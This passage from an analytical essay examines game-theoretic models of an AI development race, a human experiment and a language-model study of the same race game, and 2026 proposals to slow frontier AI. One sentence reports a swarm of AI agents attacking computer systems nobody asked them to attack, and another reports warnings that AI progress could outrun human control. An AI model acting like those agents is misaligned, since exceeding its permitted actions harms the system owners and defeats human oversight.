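- **p above 78%:** safe development spreads, and developers are better off that way.

The formulas for the two boundaries are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). Above the upper one, safety is the better choice for a developer that thinks its rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Mutual safety is already an equilibrium from 67%, but between 67% and 78% a developer must think its rival more likely to be safe than unsafe for safety to be the better choice. With five developers instead of two, the upper boundary rises to 94%, because a single unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones.

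Han and colleagues then let the setback hurt a careful rival too. In a short race this changes none of the boundaries, because a careful developer that loses to an unsafe one has earned almost nothing that the setback could take away.

In a long race, income matters more than the prize, and sharing the loss makes unsafe development more common. With Han and colleagues' usual payoffs and no monitoring, a developer that is always safe does better than an unsafe one, against an evenly split population, once p passes 64%. This threshold rises to 74% if a setback wipes out both developers, because being safe no longer protects a developer's income from its rival's mistakes.

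The boundary rises more, from 25% to 50%, for developers that start safe and then copy their rival. But the 25% is artificially low, because the payoffs in the private-loss version exempt these developers from setbacks even while they are copying an unsafe rival.

A shared setback in this game can take away only what the developers have earned, so it cannot leave them worse off than if they had never entered the race. The game therefore does not show how a much larger shared loss, D, would affect them.

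### People in an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a paper from July 2026, describes a version of this game that people played between June 2024 and July 2025. The experimenters recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. They paired participants and asked each to play a company in a technological race. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

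The company that had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. Each company also earned between 0.6 and 2.4 points a round, and unsafe choices always earned more. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose all its points from the race. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment, and a winner faced the full maximum only if it had been unsafe in every round. A company that came second faced no risk, however it had played.

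The thresholds given earlier for this game, about 51% and 92%, assume that each player is either always safe or always unsafe. They are based on expected payoffs over an average race of nine rounds. Two safe players expect 59 points each. A player who is unsafe against a safe rival expects 121.6 if there is no setback, so mutual safety is stable when the risk of a setback is above 51.5%. Two unsafe players expect 68 each without a setback, and a safe player facing an unsafe one expects 5.4, so mutual unsafe play is stable up to a risk of 92.1%.

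The same payoffs give the required trust in each treatment. The last column shows what participants actually did from the second round onward.

| Maximum risk | Stable outcomes | Required trust | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Unsafe only | No level is enough | 64.0% |
| 60% | Both | 68% | 55.8% |
| 90% | Both | 3% | 56.4% |

People were more careful where mutual safety was stable, but only by about eight percentage points. The experimenters added the 10% treatment after seeing their first results, so they had not planned this comparison. They had planned to compare 60% with 90%, and found no difference between them.

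The players' failure to respond to the stakes is striking, because raising the risk from 60% to 90% cuts the expected payoff from mutual unsafe play from 27 points to 7. At 90%, playing safe is the better choice even for a player who has little confidence that others will do the same. Safe play is the only stable outcome when the risk is above 92.1%, but no treatment had a risk that high, so the experiment didn't test whether people play safe in that case.

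Players could also change their behaviour from round to round, which makes the theory less favourable to safety. A player who plays unsafe once and then safe finishes half a step ahead of a rival who always plays safe. Even in the 90% treatment, this player has only about a 12% chance of a setback. Always playing safe is therefore never an equilibrium when players can do this.

When players choose among four simple strategies, the only equilibria at 10% and 60% involve unsafe play. At 90%, the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy the rival. Against an unsafe rival, this strategy keeps a player half a step behind, where a setback cannot happen. Behaviour should therefore have changed sharply between 60% and 90%, but it didn't. The experimenters' population model fits the data best when players copy successful strategies only weakly and often choose at random.

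### Does falling behind make people reckless?

A rival's last move predicted a player's behaviour better than the level of risk did. In the most detailed analysis, the odds that a player who had just chosen safe would now choose unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe. Players who began with an unsafe choice were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe choices later. Players' willingness to gamble, measured before the race, did not predict their choices.

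The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just been safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first choice. Among players who had just been unsafe themselves, a larger lead instead went with more unsafe choices.

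The experimenters looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, and they warn that the patterns don't prove cause and effect. The finding about rivals is more secure than the finding about falling behind, and it fits the stag hunt models, in which each side's caution depends on what it expects the other to do.

### If the setback hit both players

In these experiments, only the winner bears the loss, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm the losers. The experiments can therefore show how people weigh a prize against a danger to themselves alone, but not whether fear of a shared catastrophe would restrain them.

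If one random draw decided whether both companies lost everything, with the same chance of disaster whether one or both were unsafe, the first threshold would stay at 0.515. The second would disappear, because being careful against an unsafe rival would earn a player fewer points without reducing its danger. Mutual unsafe play would be stable at any risk below 100%, for the same reason that D cancels out in Tan's race.

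The experiment also leaves out losses beyond the points won in the race. A setback leaves the winner with nothing from the race, so D is zero. If a setback instead cost both players an additional D, mutual safety could become stable even in the 10% treatment, but only once D reached about 504 points, or five times the prize. In the 60% treatment, sharing the setback would raise the required trust from 68% to 71%, and adding a D of 100 would then lower it to 26%.

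An experimenter could test this without making participants lose their own money. Barrett and Dannenberg gave each student an extra €20 that couldn't be spent on chips, so that there was always enough to cover the loss. But no laboratory can reproduce the stakes of a real catastrophe, and people who barely distinguish between a 60% and a 90% risk of losing a few pounds might respond differently if their lives were at stake.

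### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same two-player game. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models also faced a purely private loss.

Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time. GPT-5-nano (17%), Claude Sonnet 5 (22%) and Claude Opus 5 (33%) chose it less often, while the Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. For five of the models, Pham and colleagues also report the rate of unsafe choices at each level of risk over the whole race.

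| Model | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models chose unsafe less often as the risk rose, but they still chose it more than half of the time at a 90% risk. The two OpenAI models hardly changed their choices. Claude Opus 5 followed the incentives most closely, choosing unsafe almost every time at a 10% risk and almost never at a high risk. Its average unsafe rate of 33% suggests that it was also careful at a 60% risk, where both outcomes are stable if players stick to one choice.

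People and GPT-5-nano behaved very differently despite having similar averages. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. People's races fell into all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three mostly safe ones. Simulating human competitors with copies of one model would therefore miss much of the variety that makes a real rival hard to predict.

Some of the models may also have misunderstood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time. In a separate test, showing a model the immediate consequences of each choice raised unsafe play from 52% to 61%. These results don't measure how well the seven main models understood the race,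 but they are a reason not to assume that every unsafe choice was a deliberate gamble.

Adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Han and colleagues' theory predicts that safety becomes harder to sustain as the number of competitors grows, but these results are a poor test of that prediction because each extra player also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

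Instructions about attitude toward risk had a much larger effect. Pham and colleagues told some models that their company's executive was cautious and others that the executive was willing to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If companies or governments let AI agents make decisions in a race, the agents' behavior could depend more on a sentence in their instructions than on the size of the risk.

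## Stated beliefs and the 2026 proposals to slow AI development

Nobody can run these experiments on real AI companies or governments, but their leaders have said a lot about the dangers of AI while continuing to build it. The models help show what these leaders must believe for their statements and actions to be consistent.

### How likely do people think a catastrophe is?

The medians of 5% and 10% mentioned earlier come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of more than 2,700 researchers. Roussel and colleagues add that between 38% and 51% of the respondents put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more.

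In an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which Roussel and colleagues cite, respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. That category includes harms much milder than extinction, so multiplying the 31% by the harm of extinction would overstate the expected loss.

Pollsters rarely ask the public for a probability. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the next month, 61% of Americans said that AI poses risks to humanity. These answers mix the probability of a catastrophe with its severity, since someone may worry about a 1% chance of extinction but not about a 10% chance of something milder.

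In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. Precaution also changes the risk in the race models. A stated probability is therefore partly a forecast of how developers will behave. Someone who says 10% might think the risk is 2% if developers cooperate and 18% if they race, and that cooperation and racing are equally likely.

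### What a decision to build reveals

Suppose that a mutual pause is on offer and everyone would keep to it. A developer that builds anyway must expect more than the 0 it would get from the pause. If p is the chance of catastrophe, this means that

D < V(1 − p)/p,

which is the crossover condition turned round. A developer that puts catastrophe at 10% and still builds values the loss at less than nine times the prize. At 25% the limit is three times the prize, and at 1% it is 99 times.

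These limits can conflict with a person's other beliefs. If γ is 2, the calculation based on Jones's figures implies that extinction is at least six times as bad as victory is good. Someone who accepted that figure could build at a 10% risk of extinction but not at 25%. The limits also depend on which probability we use. For the person who expects an 18% risk if developers race, a decision to race implies a loss of less than about 4.6 times the prize, rather than nine times.

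But the inference fails if the builder expects its rival to race anyway. Take the game in which a second builder adds no danger, with V = 1 and L = −1. Building is worth 1 − p − pD more than pausing if the rival pauses, and 1 − p more if the rival builds. If the developer thinks its rival will pause with probability q, it builds whenever

D < (1 − p)/(pq).

| Chance of catastrophe | Sure the rival will pause | 50% sure | 10% sure | Sure the rival will build |
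|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 198 | 990 | No limit |
| 10% | 9 | 18 | 90 | No limit |
| 25% | 3 | 6 | 30 | No limit |

A developer that puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% may regard the loss as enormous and still build because it thinks its rival will almost certainly do so. Its decision reflects its view of the rival as much as its values.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He considers it infeasible because of what rivals would do, and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great and safe AI is possible. None of these reasons implies that a catastrophe would be a modest loss. If he thought that careful development could reduce the risk to 0.1%, building AI would still be worthwhile even if a catastrophe meant a loss up to 999 times the prize. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build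 AI safely.

A developer may also think that its own work makes everyone safer. Amodei writes that the overall risk could be lower than if Anthropic didn't exist, because competitors copy its safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of these practices attracted them. As in Tan's race, a larger loss gives a developer more reason to build if it believes its work reduces the risk, whether or not that belief is correct.

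### The calls to slow down

Pacing had support inside the companies before Amodei took up the idea. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control it. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not promise to slow down, but asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown.

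On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps with different conditions:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
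3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei hopes that pacing AI development will allow an extra year or two of safety research before AI reaches critical levels of capability. He says that pacing does not mean halting.

Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported that the two rivals supported the call the same day. According to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was considering slowing down, and it had already delayed its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards.

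Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the leading firms and their profits. If so, a firm might support pacing without much fear of catastrophe, and its support would be no better a guide to its values than a decision to build.

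In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be aligned, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf also doubts that outside evaluators can do what bank supervisors do, because bank supervisors have the threat of government penalties behind them.

### Changing payoffs and changing trust

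Karpf's point about penalties is right for some values of the loss D and too pessimistic for others. Suppose V is still 1, L is −1 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. If D is 5, a developer gains 0.4 by building even when it is certain that its rival will pause, so evaluators who only confirm that the rival is pausing cannot give it a reason to pause too. If D is 15, a developer should pause once it is 60% sure that its rival will, and good evaluators might give it that much confidence.

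Penalties work differently, because they change the payoffs. With D at 5, an expected penalty above 0.4 for building makes a mutual pause stable. A penalty above 0.9 makes pausing the better choice even against a rival that is certain to build, so trust no longer matters. In his November essay, Amodei moves in this direction by proposing legislation that would include speed limits on AI's ability to improve itself and require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. The speed limits' effect on a company's payoffs would depend on the penalty for breaking them.

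American penalties cannot reach a Chinese developer in the same way. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to use the threat of "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. In the example, if permanent second place is worth −1 to China and an even race is worth −0.5, China would rather race. A threat to reduce the value of racing by more than 0.5 would reverse that choice, if China believed it. At a D of 15, the race would be worth −1.5, and China would prefer second place even without a threat.

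Amodei wants to keep American export controls while seeking a deal. China may see that combination as the permanent second place it would refuse.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks Amodei's plan does too little. He expects a safe path to take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement will probably be necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume it only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race.

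Such a pause would work by raising China's trust in the United States. Suppose China thinks there is a 30% chance that the United States will keep to a deal. It also thinks that a sincere American government would pause first 90% of the time, and an insincere one 20% of the time. Seeing the pause would raise China's confidence to about 66%, just above the 60% it needs when D is 15. But China would learn little from the pause unless pausing would do an insincere government real harm. It could do a sincere government serious harm too, since Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

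Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not depend on goodwill. The argument fits the stag hunt, though the title seems to reject it, because inspections or brakes can supply the required trust just as friendship can.

### What governments have done

On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils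 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

Audits could help American companies trust each other, if rivals learn the results. The accord changes the payoffs much less, because a company that breaks a voluntary promise risks its reputation but faces no legal penalty.

The White House has also agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. Each government could learn of the other's accidents through the hotline, but not of a secret project that had gone well. The think tank IFP wants the two governments to use their AI talks to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance.

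In 2023, China and 27 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. Yet Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion. Critics of a moratorium cite this plan as a sign that China would keep racing, but it may show only that Alibaba expects American companies to pursue superintelligence too.

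### Is the perceived cost of catastrophe rising?

Roussel and colleagues think it is and conclude that a moratorium in every state's interest may be closer than people assume. They point to two public warnings from 2023. More than 30,000 people signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They also cite the polls, the Bletchley Declaration, new government safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 order that required developers to share safety test results.

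This evidence shows that more people were paying attention, but it only weakly supports a continuing rise. The YouGov and Reuters/Ipsos polls were about a month apart and asked different questions, so they cannot show a trend. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

The evidence also provides little information about C, the size of the loss relative to a safe victory, which has to rise in Roussel and colleagues' model. Thinking a catastrophe more likely does not by itself change a person's estimate of C. If people also come to expect more from victory, their estimate may even fall. C equals D/V when a rival's safe victory is worth 0. In that case, if the loss D grows by 50% and the prize V doubles, C falls by a quarter.

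Amodei's change of mind is better evidence, because he explains it. He says that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. Both are mainly reasons to think a catastrophe is more likely, or likely to come sooner. He does warn that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but that is less than 1% of the $100 trillion prize used earlier. His larger worry is that the damage would keep growing as AI became more powerful.

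He also thinks a delay would be more useful now than in 2023, a reason separate from how likely or severe a catastrophe would be. In 2023, he thought slowing down made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thinks researchers could learn a great deal from an extra year. This makes delay more effective at reducing risk, so a smaller potential loss, D, is enough to justify it. If a delay gives up a tenth of the prize and cuts the risk by one percentage point, D must be at least ten times the prize. If it cuts the risk by five points, D need only be twice the prize.

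If people come to believe a catastrophe is more likely, the effect is less certain than if they come to believe it would be more severe. In Roussel and colleagues' model with two equal states, a larger C (the severity of a catastrophe relative to the prize for winning) always favours pausing. A higher risk from racing can raise or lower the C needed to rule out mutual racing, depending on whether racing has also become faster. To find out whether C is rising, a survey would have to ask the same people more than once how bad a catastrophe would be compared with winning.
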